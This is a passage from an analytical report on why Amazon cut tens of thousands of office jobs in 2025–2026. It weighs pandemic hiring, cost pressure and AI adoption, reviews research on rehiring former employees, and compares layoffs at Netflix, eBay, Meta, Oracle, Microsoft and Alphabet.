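Jassy has given cost as a reason for cuts before. In November 2022, as the earlier series of cuts began, Fortune (2022) quoted him as saying that Amazon "needed to streamline our costs" in an uncertain economy. By October 2025, however, quarterly sales were up 13% to $180.2 billion, according to Gizmodo. This makes the denial of a financial motive somewhat more believable.

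But Galetti's phrase about moving resources to the "biggest bets" describes a different financial motive. A company with plenty of money can still cut jobs in one area because it would rather spend the money in another. This motive fits the record better than a shortage of money does, and it would explain why Amazon approached former employees about AI and cloud jobs after cutting thousands of other jobs.

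### Whether pandemic hiring can explain cuts in 2025 and 2026

Amazon had 798,000 employees in 2019, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. The later totals in the table are from Amazon's annual reports. The office figures are press estimates from September 2021, January 2023 and October 2025, and the last column is the difference between the totals and the office figures.

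| End of year | All employees | Office employees | Warehouse, delivery and other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 798,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2020 | 1,298,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2021 | 1,608,000 | about 275,000 | about 1.33 million |
| 2022 | 1,541,000 | 300,000 to 350,000 | 1.19 to 1.24 million |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2024 | 1,556,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
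| 2025 | 1,576,000 | about 350,000 | about 1.23 million |

Amazon added 810,000 people in 2020 and 2021, most of whom cannot have been office staff. Even if Amazon had hired all 275,000 of its office employees in those two years, the other 535,000 people would have been in warehouses, delivery and similar work. The doubling of Amazon's workforce during the pandemic is therefore weak evidence about whether it had too many engineers or recruiters.

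After 2021, the warehouse and delivery workforce shrank by about 100,000, while the number of office employees rose by about 75,000. Amazon had planned part of that office growth by September 2021, near the end of the boom, when Jassy told Reuters that the company intended to hire 55,000 people for corporate and technology jobs. Many of the people who joined Amazon's offices in the "pandemic hiring" therefore arrived in 2022, so a cut in October 2025 came three or four years, rather than five, after they did.

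The cuts of 2022 and 2023 fit the pandemic explanation well. They came as soon as growth slowed, and the first reports mentioned devices, retail and human resources, which had all expanded with online shopping. But estimates put Amazon's office workforce at 350,000 at most in January 2023, before most of the 27,000 job cuts, and at about 350,000 again in October 2025. If these are right, Amazon must have hired more than 20,000 people in between, on top of replacing those who left, and the pandemic does not explain hiring in 2024.

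That conclusion depends on the figure of 350,000 office employees, which is weak because journalists may have kept repeating it after it was out of date. If they did, Amazon might have had closer to 325,000 office employees before the large rounds of cuts, and the burst of hiring might not have happened.

Amazon's sales rose from $470 billion in 2021 to $717 billion in 2025, an increase of about 28% after US inflation. Its office workforce grew by about 27%. So by the time of the first large round, Amazon had roughly as many office employees relative to its inflation-adjusted sales as it had in 2021. The business had grown enough to absorb the people it hired after 2021, but it could still have had too many office employees, because 2021 was itself a boom year and AWS can grow without a matching increase in staff.

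Amazon could also have corrected the surplus without layoffs. If 8% of 350,000 office employees resign or retire each year, 28,000 jobs fall vacant. By leaving half of them empty, Amazon would have removed 30,000 jobs in a little over two years. This would not have worked perfectly, because people don't always leave the teams that are too large. But if there was still a surplus in late 2025, it was partly because managers had kept refilling jobs.

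Jassy's argument explains the delay better than Bezos's. Fast hiring created layers as well as jobs, and a layer can last until somebody redesigns the organisation, because the company replaces the people who resign from it. That makes a correction several years later plausible, but on this account the pandemic explains only where the layers came from, and the September 2024 decision explains why Amazon removed them when it did.

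Hiring for the lockdowns does not explain some of the later cuts. Amazon set up its AGI group in 2023, so the July 2026 cut there can hardly have corrected that hiring, even if some of the staff had transferred from older teams.

### Whether the record fits AI doing the work

Amazon's two largest rounds of cuts came first, and the known cuts since January 2026 add up to less than a tenth of those two. If AI were replacing office staff directly, the cuts should have grown as the tools improved. Amazon might be reducing its workforce less visibly, by not replacing people who leave, but it has not published the figures that would show this.

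The units that lost jobs fit the AI explanation better. AI can do part of the work in software development, customer service and seller support. Human resources, which lost jobs in both large rounds and again in December 2026, is one of the administrative functions where Jassy planned to use AI agents. However, a company that expects to hire fewer people also needs fewer recruiters, whether or not it uses AI. The cuts in robotics and AGI are harder to explain by AI, since those teams build the technology that is supposed to replace other people's work.

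The job levels of the workers who were cut are mixed evidence on whether AI replaced them. The filings list many junior and mid-level developers, which is consistent with AI taking over routine programming. But Schlosser reports that the Washington cuts disclosed in August 2026 also included senior software managers, and Amazon is unlikely to have given their jobs to AI.

Hiring AI specialists while cutting other jobs matches the forecast in the June memo, but it would also happen if Amazon had simply changed its priorities. A better test would be whether Amazon later hires people to do the same work as the developers and customer service staff it laid off, which would show that AI had not made their jobs unnecessary.

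### How the explanations fit together

A single job cut can have several of these causes. Suppose a manager in Stores runs a team that grew from six developers to ten during 2021 and 2022. The manager has read Jassy's memo and expects that in two years eight people with better AI tools will do the same work. When executives ask for a simpler structure, the manager merges two projects and gives up two jobs. AI doesn't yet do any of the work of the two people who lose their jobs, but the manager might have fought to keep them if he or she hadn't expected better tools.

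In this example, Amazon could truthfully call the cut a change in structure and deny that AI was doing the work, even though AI had helped cause the cut. Galetti came close to saying this in her October 2025 message, when she gave the speed of AI as a reason for having fewer layers. Jassy's "not right now at least" is also consistent with this.

If AI improves as much as the manager expects, the eight remaining developers will have two difficult years before their workload becomes reasonable again. If it doesn't, they will keep the extra work or Amazon will have to hire again.

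Bezos's reported claim that Amazon has had no AI-related layoffs is harder to reconcile with the company's other statements. It may be true if "AI-related" covers only layoffs in which AI took over an employee's tasks, but it conflicts with Galetti's message if the term also covers cuts Amazon made to keep up with competitors who use AI.

### Why executives might understate or overstate AI's role

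Amazon has a practical reason to play down AI as a cause of layoffs. It wants its engineers to use AI tools constantly and find new uses for them, but employees have a reason to hold back if they believe each success brings their own dismissal closer. The open letter of November 2025 shows that some already believed this. Jassy's memo had added to that fear. Fortune (2025) summarised it as a warning to hundreds of thousands of employees that AI was coming for their jobs.

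Amazon also has a political reason to be cautious about blaming AI for job cuts. Earlier in 2025, the White House attacked the company over a plan to explain the cost of tariffs to shoppers, and Trump praised Bezos when Amazon backed down, according to CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*. Admitting that AI had eliminated 14,000 office jobs would have attracted far more attention than a label about tariffs.

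Bezos is also co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company, and his space company, Blue Origin, hopes to build data centres in orbit (Fore, 2026, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*). Public fear of AI could lead to rules that hurt both companies and Amazon. In the Fox interview, he predicted that AI would cause a shortage of workers because families would be able to live on one income. According to Mullick, he did not explain how higher productivity would raise their pay. Blaming the pandemic for the job cuts helps him avoid the objection that AI is already putting people out of work.

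Amazon has commercial reasons to exaggerate AI's role in the cuts. Investors may prefer to hear that a company needs fewer people because its technology is better than that it hired too many. Amazon also sells AI tools to businesses that hope to save labour, so showing that the tools save labour at Amazon would help sell them. Much of Jassy's June memo promotes Amazon's AI products. Before the forecast about jobs, it describes the company's AI chips, models and coding tools, and mentions that nearly half a million outside sellers use its AI services.

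These incentives help show which statements deserve more weight. On the October 2025 call, Jassy denied that AI had already made 14,000 jobs unnecessary, although the investors he was addressing would probably have welcomed that claim. US securities law also penalises executives who seriously mislead investors. But employees and politicians were listening too, two days after the layoffs, and his words "not really" are vague enough to be hard to disprove.

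The most credible part of Jassy's answer is the qualification "not right now at least." He had no reason to add it if he wanted only to reassure staff, since it implied that AI might drive the next cuts. Amazon has made many more cuts since then. In her January message, Galetti neither repeated nor withdrew Jassy's denial, and neither did the spokesperson in October and December 2026.

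## Recruiting former employees for AI and cloud jobs

In August 2026, about two months before the Stores cut, Amazon's recruiters emailed former employees, including some the company had laid off, about jobs in AI and cloud computing. Business Insider obtained some of the emails and reported on them in late September. If Amazon wanted the laid-off employees back for their old work, it had probably cut some jobs it still needed, but the emails are little evidence either way if it wanted them for different work.

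### The emails and Amazon's reply

One group of emails came from recruiters in the AWS organisation that builds AI agents, which Vice President Swami Sivasubramanian oversees. They contacted former employees who had worked on AI and machine learning. One recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative", according to Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026). A boomerang hire is someone who returns to a former employer.

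A recruiter for AWS's finance department wrote to a former employee who had left on good terms. The person would reportedly need only a short round of interviews before the offer stage. The recruiter also asked whether Amazon's return-to-office policy had been the main reason for leaving, so that Amazon could consider the person's preferences on remote work and location in future.

Haley Silva, an Amazon spokeswoman, replied that rehiring former employees was a long-standing practice across the company, and that people it had laid off could be eligible. She said the recruiters were filling existing vacancies and were not specifically looking for people who had left over office attendance. The attendance rule had not changed. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help* that Amazon also disputed that the outreach was a new hiring strategy for AI.

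There is good evidence that the practice is old. In October 2022, a month before the earlier series of job cuts began, AWS (2022) published an article about why former staff were coming back, featuring an employee who had returned in 2019 after five years away. In 2023 Ian Wilson, the AWS vice president for human resources, told employees that many of the people laid off that year could still be rehired and that Amazon should consider how to approach those who wanted to return. His remark suggests that laid-off people could already apply but that Amazon did not yet contact them systematically, so campaigns like Sivasubramanian's may be newer than the policy of allowing rehires.

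Amazon has not disclosed how many people it contacted, how many of them it had laid off or how many it rehired, so the scale of the campaign behind the published emails is unknown.

The dates also rule out some possible recipients. Nobody who lost a job in the October cut had left Amazon by August. The same is probably true of the staff cut from the AGI group in July, whose 90 days of pay would have lasted until about 20 October. Those staff could have applied for an internal transfer to Sivasubramanian's organisation.

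### Why a company cuts and hires at the same time

The simplest reason is that the jobs require different skills. A company that needs fewer recruiters and more machine learning engineers can rarely retrain the recruiters as engineers in a few months. Amazon's divisions also have different needs. Cutting ten jobs in Stores does not fill ten vacancies at AWS, where sales are growing about six times as fast as in the North American retail segment.

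Employees whose jobs are cut could in principle transfer to AI and cloud jobs, but only if a vacancy opens during their internal search period. For most US employees cut in January 2026, that period ended in late April. If a suitable AWS job opened in August, Amazon would have to rehire one of them to fill it from this group.

Former employees are also cheaper to recruit and train. Amazon can shorten their interviews with less risk because it has records of their work, and they need less training because they already know its systems. If a new hire on $250,000 a year works at half speed for six months and a returning employee for only three, the extra three months cost Amazon about $31,000.

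Competition for AI specialists makes these savings more attractive, because experienced people who are out of work are hard to find. Ramesh cites CNBC's reporting that about 20% of the software engineers Google hired for AI work in 2025 had worked there before.

Salesforce, a business software company, cut jobs and tried to rehire former workers in the same year, before the current demand for AI staff. Royle (2023), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff is hiring again*, reports that Benioff encouraged former workers to apply for about 3,300 openings, months after Salesforce laid off about 10% of its staff. That layoff removed roughly 8,000 jobs, so filling every opening would still have left the company smaller than before.

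### Whether some of the cuts were mistakes

Some journalists read the emails as an admission of error. In the Swedish article *Amazon kryper till korset* (roughly, "Amazon eats humble pie"), Stenlund (2026) suggests that some of the dismissals may have been premature. Derler, who worked on research at the workforce analytics company Visier, made a similar point about the technology industry, telling IT Brew (2023) that companies may have overcorrected for their earlier over-hiring and realised too late that they were losing people who knew how the business worked.

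A few invitations to laid-off people are weak evidence of this, because companies ordinarily rehire some of the people they lay off. Ramesh reports that Visier found employers eventually take back about 5.3% of laid-off workers. At that rate, Amazon would rehire about 1,600 of the people affected by its two large rounds of layoffs, even if it had made no more mistakes than usual.

In a survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, three in ten US hiring managers who had eliminated jobs after introducing AI said they later had to hire for the same or similar roles. The survey doesn't show what share of the eliminated jobs came back, because a manager who cut ten jobs and refilled one would count the same as a manager who refilled all ten.

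It can also be unclear whether an individual rehiring reverses a layoff. The Tribune describes a marketing employee whom Amazon laid off in January 2023 and rehired four months later on the same team, but in a new position covering a different line of business.

Amazon's personnel records could settle much of the question by showing whether each returning employee had resigned or been laid off, how long they were away, and how closely the new job resembled the old one. The outreach would have little to do with the layoffs if most were machine learning specialists who had resigned to join competitors. But if many were laid-off developers returning to their old teams within a year, Amazon would have cut too far.

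The records would also have to cover jobs that Amazon refilled with newcomers. A company that dismisses an engineer and hires someone new for the same work has made the same mistake as one that rehires the engineer, but a count of rehired employees would miss it. Refilling a job doesn't always mean that cutting it was unreasonable. AWS's sales growth nearly doubled in a year, so a manager could have cut a job based on a sensible forecast and needed it again when demand rose faster than expected.

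If Amazon refills a job within about four months, it saves nothing, because the salary it stops paying takes that long to cover the severance. It also loses the person's work while the job is empty.

### How common boomerang hires are

*Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* (Richardson, 2025) reports that boomerang hires, former employees who return, made up 35% of new hires in March 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, according to US figures from the payroll company ADP. This was the highest share for any March since ADP's figures began in 2018, and March has little seasonal hiring to inflate it (HR Brew, 2025).

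The share depends heavily on how returning employees are defined. ADP counts anyone who was active on an employer's payroll, became inactive for any reason and then returned. According to IT Brew, an earlier Visier study counted only people who had resigned within the previous three years.

| Source | New hires covered | Period | Share who had worked there before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | all industries | March 2025 | 35% |
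| Richardson | information sector | March 2025 | nearly two thirds |
| IT Brew | many industries | January 2019 to April 2022 | 28% |
| IT Brew | technology | January 2019 to April 2022 | 14% |
| Ramesh | Google's software engineers for AI | 2025 | about 20% |

鲍 misleadingly describes the two-thirds figure as the share in the technology industry. The figure is for the information sector, which in US statistics also includes film, broadcasting and publishing, and film companies often rehire the same people for each new project. The figure was also unusually high that month, compared with the sector's average of 45% over the previous 12 months.

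A high share can also mean that companies are hiring few other people. If an employer hires 30 former employees and 70 newcomers one year, then 30 and 50 the next, the share rises from 30% to 37.5% even though the number of rehires stays the same. Richardson notes that by 2025 employers had become more cautious about hiring, and workers about changing jobs. These figures predate Amazon's two large rounds, so they don't show whether the layoffs of 2025 and 2026 led to more rehiring.

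### How well returning employees do

*In with the Old?* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on corporate jobs. It followed 2,053 rehired former employees and 10,858 other outside hires at a large US health care company over eight years. It compared managers' ratings of the two groups in their first job after joining or rejoining, allowing for differences in pay grade, type of work, location and year.

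The boomerang hires' ratings were 0.09 standard deviations higher, enough to move an employee from the middle of the ranking to above about 54% of colleagues. The advantage was 0.12 to 0.15 in jobs that required more cooperation or administrative coordination, and it was also larger in teams with few recent outside hires. The researchers attribute the advantage to knowledge of how the company works. Better selection is an unlikely explanation, because the boomerang hires' ratings before they left had been slightly below their colleagues'.

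For Amazon, the reason people left matters more than this average. Of the 509 boomerang hires whose earlier history the researchers knew, 53% had lost their jobs through job cuts or the sale of a business. After returning, those who had resigned received ratings 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who had left involuntarily. On a rough calculation from these figures, those who had resigned did about 0.25 standard deviations better than new hires, while those who had lost their jobs did no better and perhaps slightly worse. Amazon would therefore gain more from winning back specialists who left for Google or OpenAI than from rehiring people it laid off.

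Amazon may be able to choose better than the health care company, whose hiring managers could not see former employees' old ratings, although higher ratings before leaving predicted higher ratings after returning. People who returned to the same manager did considerably better than other boomerang hires, but Amazon has removed many managers. Knowledge of the company also goes out of date, especially in AI. In one email, a recruiter wrote that "a lot has changed since you were here".

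*Welcome Back?* (Arnold, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020) found less benefit from rehiring at a large US retail chain. The study compared 1,318 former employees rehired as trainee shop managers with 20,850 outside hires and 8,546 people promoted from within. The rehired managers performed about as well as they had before they left. They also matched the other two groups approximately in their first year, but by the third year both groups outperformed them by about 4%.

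The studies may have reached different results because they covered different jobs. Shops in one chain work in much the same way, so a newcomer can learn the routine within a year. Learning whose agreement a corporate project needs can take longer. Amazon's AI and finance jobs are more like those at the health care company. The retail study is also a poor guide to rehiring laid-off staff, because about 95% of the rehired managers whose reason for leaving was clear had left voluntarily.

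The evidence on how long rehired employees stay is mixed. At the retailer, rehired managers were about twice as likely to leave at any given time as outside hires with similar ratings. At the health care company, rehired employees were no more likely to resign than new hires. The company promoted them from their first job at a 55% higher rate than new hires, but also dismissed them at a 33% higher rate, perhaps because managers expected them to perform well sooner.

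Returning employees in Visier's study earned about 25% more than when they left. However, they had resigned, and they would have received some of the increase anyway if they had stayed for up to three more years. Laid-off workers have less bargaining power, and IT Brew reported in 2023 that large technology companies were inviting some of them back on unfavourable terms.

Leaving a company and returning does not seem to help a career. Keller and colleagues compared 266 rehired employees with people who had held the same jobs and stayed. On average, the rehired employees returned 0.71 pay grades above their old jobs, while those who stayed had risen 1.24 grades.

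The finance recruiter had good reason to ask about office attendance. Arnold and colleagues found that managers who left the retailer a second time tended to leave for the same kind of reason as the first time. Someone who resigned from Amazon to avoid working in the office five days a week would return to the same rule and could easily resign again.

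## Job cuts at Netflix, eBay and other technology companies

Netflix and eBay each cut about 1,000 jobs within two weeks of Amazon's October 2026 job cuts in its Stores business. Neither company builds data centres on anything like Amazon's scale, so their cuts are a rough test of whether technology companies are cutting office jobs to pay for AI equipment.

| | Amazon | Netflix | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
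| Date in October 2026 | 7 (confirmed) | 14 | 20 |
| Jobs cut | fewer than 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of staff | at most 0.3% of office staff | 6% | 9% |
| Teams | mainly Stores | mostly product, technology, legal and human resources | not disclosed |
| Countries | US, India and UK, possibly others | no breakdown reported | not disclosed |
| Latest growth in revenue | 12% (third quarter) | 11.8% (third quarter) | 15% (second quarter) |

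The companies cut similar numbers of jobs, but Netflix and eBay cut far larger shares of their workforces. At Amazon, which has 350,000 corporate employees, Netflix's 6% cut would equal 21,000 jobs and eBay's 9% cut would equal 31,500, slightly more than Amazon's two large rounds combined.

The companies also gave similar explanations. Amazon said it wanted a structure that would help it "deliver on our priorities". Netflix's chief executives wrote of being "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources", and eBay of "aligning our teams and resources with our top strategic priorities". This wording would suit all three companies equally well, although their businesses differ, so it is weak evidence about why any of them cut jobs.

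### Netflix's slower growth and rising profit target

Ted Sarandos and Greg Peters, who run Netflix together, announced the 6% cut in a memo to staff. Netflix had about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026), so the cut is about 960 jobs. "Nearly 1,000" is therefore accurate for Netflix, though it was not accurate in the headlines about Amazon.

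The cut also reached the television and film divisions. *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs* (Lang, 2026) names two animation managers who lost their jobs. The round was Netflix's largest since 2022, when the company cut about 450 jobs after losing subscribers for the first time in more than a decade (Jayaprakash and Mehraj, 2026, *Netflix cuts about 6% of jobs in biggest layoff since 2022*). Between those two rounds, Netflix laid off dozens of the 6,000 people in its product division, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Product Team Hit With Layoffs*.

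Netflix was much stronger financially in 2026 than in 2022. Its net income had risen 26% in 2025, to $11 billion. In *25 years ago, Netflix laid off a third of its employees*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a company with "plenty of money and a growth problem". Revenue growth slowed from 16% in the first quarter of 2026 to 13% in the second and 11.8% in the third, the slowest in three years (Stout, *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*). Revenue itself rose from $12.56 billion in the second quarter to $12.87 billion in the third, so the mxdwn Movies headline *Massive Netflix Layoffs Include Top Executives, Following Lowest Quarterly Revenue* (2026) confuses growth with revenue.

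Slower growth matters more at Netflix because the company told shareholders in its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* that it intends to raise its operating margin every year. Its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* sets a target of 31.5% for 2026, up from 29.5% in 2025. If Netflix wanted a margin of 32.5% in 2027, its costs could grow by about 14% if revenue grew by 16%, but by only about 10% if revenue grew by 11.5%, the company's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026.

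The cost of shows and films could use up most of that allowance. Netflix spreads this cost over several years, much as Amazon depreciates a server, and expected the annual charge to grow by about 10% in 2026. If the charge grows by 10% again, the cost of everything else, including office staff, can grow by no more than 10%.

Cutting 1,000 jobs saves $350 million a year, assuming each job costs $350,000 a year. That is about 0.7% of Netflix's forecast revenue for 2026, so the cut alone could account for most of a one-percentage-point rise in the margin. The savings would pay for only about six days of Netflix's spending on shows and films, which Fortune (2026) put at up to $20 billion for the year. As at Amazon, the cut does much more to raise reported profit than to fund the company's largest investment.

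Hiring is another possible cause. Netflix had about 14,000 employees at the end of 2024 and added more in 2025, long after the pandemic. The cut removed roughly half as many jobs as the company added that year.

Investors also worried about how much time people spend watching Netflix. Stout cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the average member watched 66 hours a month in the first half of 2023 and about 49 hours by October 2026. On the call about third-quarter results, Sarandos and Peters pointed to the soft American market when they discussed replacing Bela Bajaria, the head of content. The soft market is a plausible reason for replacing the person who chooses the shows, but it explains the cuts to lawyers and recruiters less directly.

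Lang suspects that Netflix timed the layoffs to please investors before it published those results on 20 October. If so, it had little success, as the shares rose 0.7% on the day of the memo and fell about 7% in after-hours trading six days later. ABC News' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026) reports that profit had nonetheless beaten expectations.

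### Whether AI had a part in Netflix's cut

ABC News, Jayaprakash and Mehraj, and CBS News' *Netflix is cutting 6% of its workforce as its revenue growth slows* quote passages of the memo, none of which mention AI. Netflix promised to "invest aggressively in high-impact areas", which could include AI, but the quoted passages do not name the areas. Jayaprakash and Mehraj link the cut to competition from older media companies and YouTube, an explanation that Netflix itself did not give.

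Netflix uses AI to make programmes, and Sarandos said in July that a documentary included 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage that Netflix had produced "twice as fast and at half the cost". But savings in film production cannot explain most of the October cuts, which were in product, technology, legal and human resources teams. AI coding tools could have reduced the number of engineers Netflix needed, as they could have at Amazon, but this is an inference from what the tools can do, and nothing in the quoted passages supports it.

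Netflix also has an older reason to prefer small teams. In 2001, when it had about 120 employees, it ran short of money and laid off a third of them. Patty McCord, who then ran human resources, recalls that those who remained did twice the work and enjoyed it more. McCord and co-founder Reed Hastings concluded that a few exceptional people get more done than a larger group, an idea they called "talent density".

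The story comes from people who kept their jobs, and the remaining staff of a start-up fighting for survival may work harder for reasons that don't apply to a company with 16,000 employees. Lichtenberg notes that Sarandos and Peters have not described the 2026 cut as an attempt to raise talent density. Still, the story shows that executives believed in smaller teams long before generative AI existed. Jassy's remark that there is "no award for having a big team" reflects the same belief, so such remarks are poor evidence that AI has changed how many people a company needs.

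### eBay's two rounds and its unwelcome bidder

eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, announced the cut of about 9% in a memo on the evening of 20 October, according to Morton (2026), in *eBay Cuts 9% Of Workforce In Second Major Round Of Layoffs*. The memo gave no number of jobs. Betz (2026), in *eBay to cut about 1,000 jobs in second round of layoffs*, puts it at about 1,000, and eBay gave the news agency AFP the same figure, as 杨 (2026) reports in *eBay 全球裁员 9%，约 1100 人受影响*.

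The headline of 杨's article gives 1,100 job cuts instead, which is 9% of the 12,300 people eBay employed at the end of 2025. But eBay had already cut about 800 jobs in February. If it made no other changes, about 11,500 people remained, and 9% of that is about 1,035. The two rounds together removed about 1,800 jobs, or 15% of the staff at the start of the year.

Like Amazon, eBay cut jobs while it was doing well. It grew by 8% in 2025 and 17% in the first half of 2026, after almost no growth in 2022 and 2023. Iannone told staff that the strategy was working and that eBay had to make "thoughtful choices about where we focus and invest". Neither the parts of the memo that Morton quotes nor eBay's statement to Morton mentions AI.

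eBay had a reason to cut costs that Amazon did not. In May 2026 Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of the video game retailer GameStop, offered about $56 billion for the company and proposed to cut its expenses by $2 billion a year. Cohen said that eBay "does not require 11-and-a-half-thousand employees" and that he could run such a business from his house. eBay's board rejected the offer, but GameStop has since raised its stake to about 9.8%.

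A board that rejects a bid has to persuade shareholders that the current managers can do at least as well as the bidder, and cutting costs is one way to do so. Assuming each job costs $250,000 a year, eBay's October cut would save about $250 million a year, an eighth of what Cohen demanded. eBay has not said whether the bid influenced the decision. The February cut came three months before GameStop's offer, so the bid can't be the whole explanation.

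Some employees who lost their jobs in February said eBay was moving their work overseas. The cuts that month fell heavily on engineering, payments and finance jobs in California. When a company moves a job to a cheaper country, a person still does the work, so the cut does not show that AI has replaced the worker or that the company needs fewer people. eBay would not tell Morton whether it would relocate or replace any of the October jobs.

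In July eBay bought Depop, a second-hand clothing marketplace. Companies often cut duplicate office jobs after an acquisition, although eBay did not give this as a reason for its cuts.

### What the contrast with Amazon can establish

In 2024 Netflix spent about $440 million on property and equipment, and eBay spent about $460 million. Amazon plans to spend about $600 million a day in 2026, more than either company spent in all of 2024. Neither Netflix nor eBay could have needed to cut 1,000 jobs to finance data centres.

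Netflix and eBay show that a technology company can make deep job cuts in a good year without a large building programme. This weakens the argument that Amazon must have cut jobs to pay for data centres because it raised its capital spending at the same time. Amazon might have made similar cuts without the spending. But companies can cut jobs for different reasons, so these examples don't rule out data centre costs as a factor at Amazon.

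Capital spending figures are also little help in judging whether AI is doing the work. A company can use AI without owning the equipment that runs it. Netflix runs most of its service on computers it rents from AWS, and both Netflix and eBay can buy coding assistants by subscription. These are operating expenses, so a company could cut staff to pay for AI without raising its capital spending. These expenses would normally be far smaller than the cost of building data centres, but neither company has published what it spends on AI tools.

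A better test of the financing explanation needs companies that build data centres too.

### Cuts at Meta, Oracle and Microsoft

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has linked job cuts to its investments more openly than Amazon has. In January 2026 it cut about 1,500 jobs in Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. A spokesperson said Meta was moving investment from virtual worlds to wearable devices and would reinvest the savings in wearables. Since AI features are a main selling point of Meta's glasses, this was partly a move towards AI products.

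In April Meta told staff it would cut about 10% of its workforce, or roughly 8,000 jobs, and leave about 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, wrote that the cut would make the company more efficient and help offset its other investments. Later that month Meta raised its forecast of capital spending for 2026 to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It had spent about $72 billion in 2025.

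Even so, the saving is small compared with the spending. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year, the cut would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 5% of the increase in capital spending at the midpoint of that range. By the same measure, the $7.5 billion a year saved by Amazon's two large rounds of cuts is about 8% of its planned increase.

Job cuts could not fund either Meta's or Amazon's data centres, but Meta's executives still gave the cost of their investments as a reason for cutting jobs. Amazon's executives could have reasoned the same way, so the small size of the savings relative to the spending does not prove that the spending played no part in Amazon's cuts.

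Job cuts could cover a much larger share of capital spending at Oracle, a business software company that also rents out data centres, than at Amazon. Oracle planned to spend about $50 billion on equipment in the financial year that ended in May 2026, up from $21 billion the year before, and its free cash flow had already turned negative. In January 2026 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash flow. That would equal 16% to 20% of Oracle's capital spending for the year, while the savings from cutting 30,000 jobs at Amazon equal about 3% of its budget.

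Oracle began cutting thousands of jobs at the end of March but did not publish a total, so the analysts' range is an estimate. Oracle has told investors that AI coding tools let it build software with fewer people, and that it was reorganising its developers into smaller groups. Of these companies, Oracle's management has said most clearly that AI is doing some of the work. But Oracle sells AI services and needed to reassure its lenders, so it had good reasons to present the cuts as progress.

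Microsoft's staff reductions are harder to classify. In April 2026 it offered voluntary retirement to US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, about 7% of its US staff. People who accept such an offer leave the payroll without appearing in layoff counts. Microsoft's capital spending reached $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, two thirds more than a year earlier, but it presented the offer as a choice for long-serving staff, not as a way to pay for data centres.

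Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in May and July 2025, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in late July that total headcount was relatively unchanged, because the company had kept hiring.

### Three ways AI could lead to job cuts

A company may cut jobs because AI can do the work, because it is saving on pay to offset high AI spending, or because it is moving staff and money to new products. The table classifies each company by what its managers have said and how well the figures fit those statements.

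| Company | AI does the work | Payroll savings help to pay for AI | Staff or money moves towards AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | unclear: Jassy forecast it in June 2025 but denied it for the October 2025 round | unclear: savings are small beside the spending, and Jassy denied a financial motive | likely: it hired for AI and cloud jobs while cutting others |
| Netflix | unclear: the quoted parts of the memo don't mention AI | unlikely: it has no large building programme | unclear: it did not name its "high-impact areas" |
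| eBay | unclear: neither its statement nor the quoted parts of the memo mention AI | unlikely: it has no large building programme | unclear: it did not name its priorities |
| Meta | unclear: efficiency was a stated reason, but that need not mean AI | yes, by its own account, though only a small part | yes, in part, at Reality Labs |
| Oracle | yes, by its own account, for software developers | likely: it was short of cash and the possible savings were large | unclear |
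| Microsoft | unclear | unclear | unclear |

AI may still have played a part in the cuts marked "unclear" in the first column. Companies rarely publish how many people a task required before and after they introduced AI, and they are unlikely to do so in a short memo about layoffs. The entries for Meta and Oracle are firmer partly because their executives said more.

Amazon is most like Meta in how it spends money and most like eBay in how it explained its October cut. Like Netflix, it has cut human resources and technology staff. Unlike Netflix and eBay, it had neither a marked slowdown in its main source of profit nor a hostile shareholder demanding savings.

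### Alphabet's growing workforce

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and in February 2026 it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Its workforce grew by about 7,500 people, or 4%, to 190,820 in 2025, even though Google made small cuts and offered some teams voluntary departures. Heavy spending on AI therefore does not force a company to shrink, at least in the first years.

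Alphabet could afford its data centres more easily than Amazon. Its free cash flow in 2025 was about $73 billion, compared with Amazon's $11.2 billion, so its managers were under less pressure to find savings elsewhere. Oracle was already spending more than it earned and cut thousands of jobs. Both cases fit the financing explanation, but Meta fits it less well. Meta had about $44 billion of free cash flow in 2025, four times as much as Amazon, yet it announced a cut of 10% of its staff, a slightly larger share than Amazon cut from its office staff in its two large rounds.

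Google also removed managers without reducing its total staff. In August 2025 one of its executives told employees that the company had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier, and that many of the former managers had stayed as individual contributors. Amazon had used a similar method to meet its target for fewer managers by March 2025. Google flattened its organisation and expanded its data centres while its workforce grew, so these two policies alone do not explain why Amazon later cut 30,000 office jobs.

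## What the evidence says about AI and job losses

US employers attributed 1,265 job cuts to AI in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of announced cuts. The number rose about 17-fold in a month, far faster than AI's ability to replace people could have improved, so most of the increase must come from which companies announced cuts and how they explained them.

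### The reasons employers give

Challenger adds up the cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. The table's totals come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), and its AI counts come from Human Resources Director.

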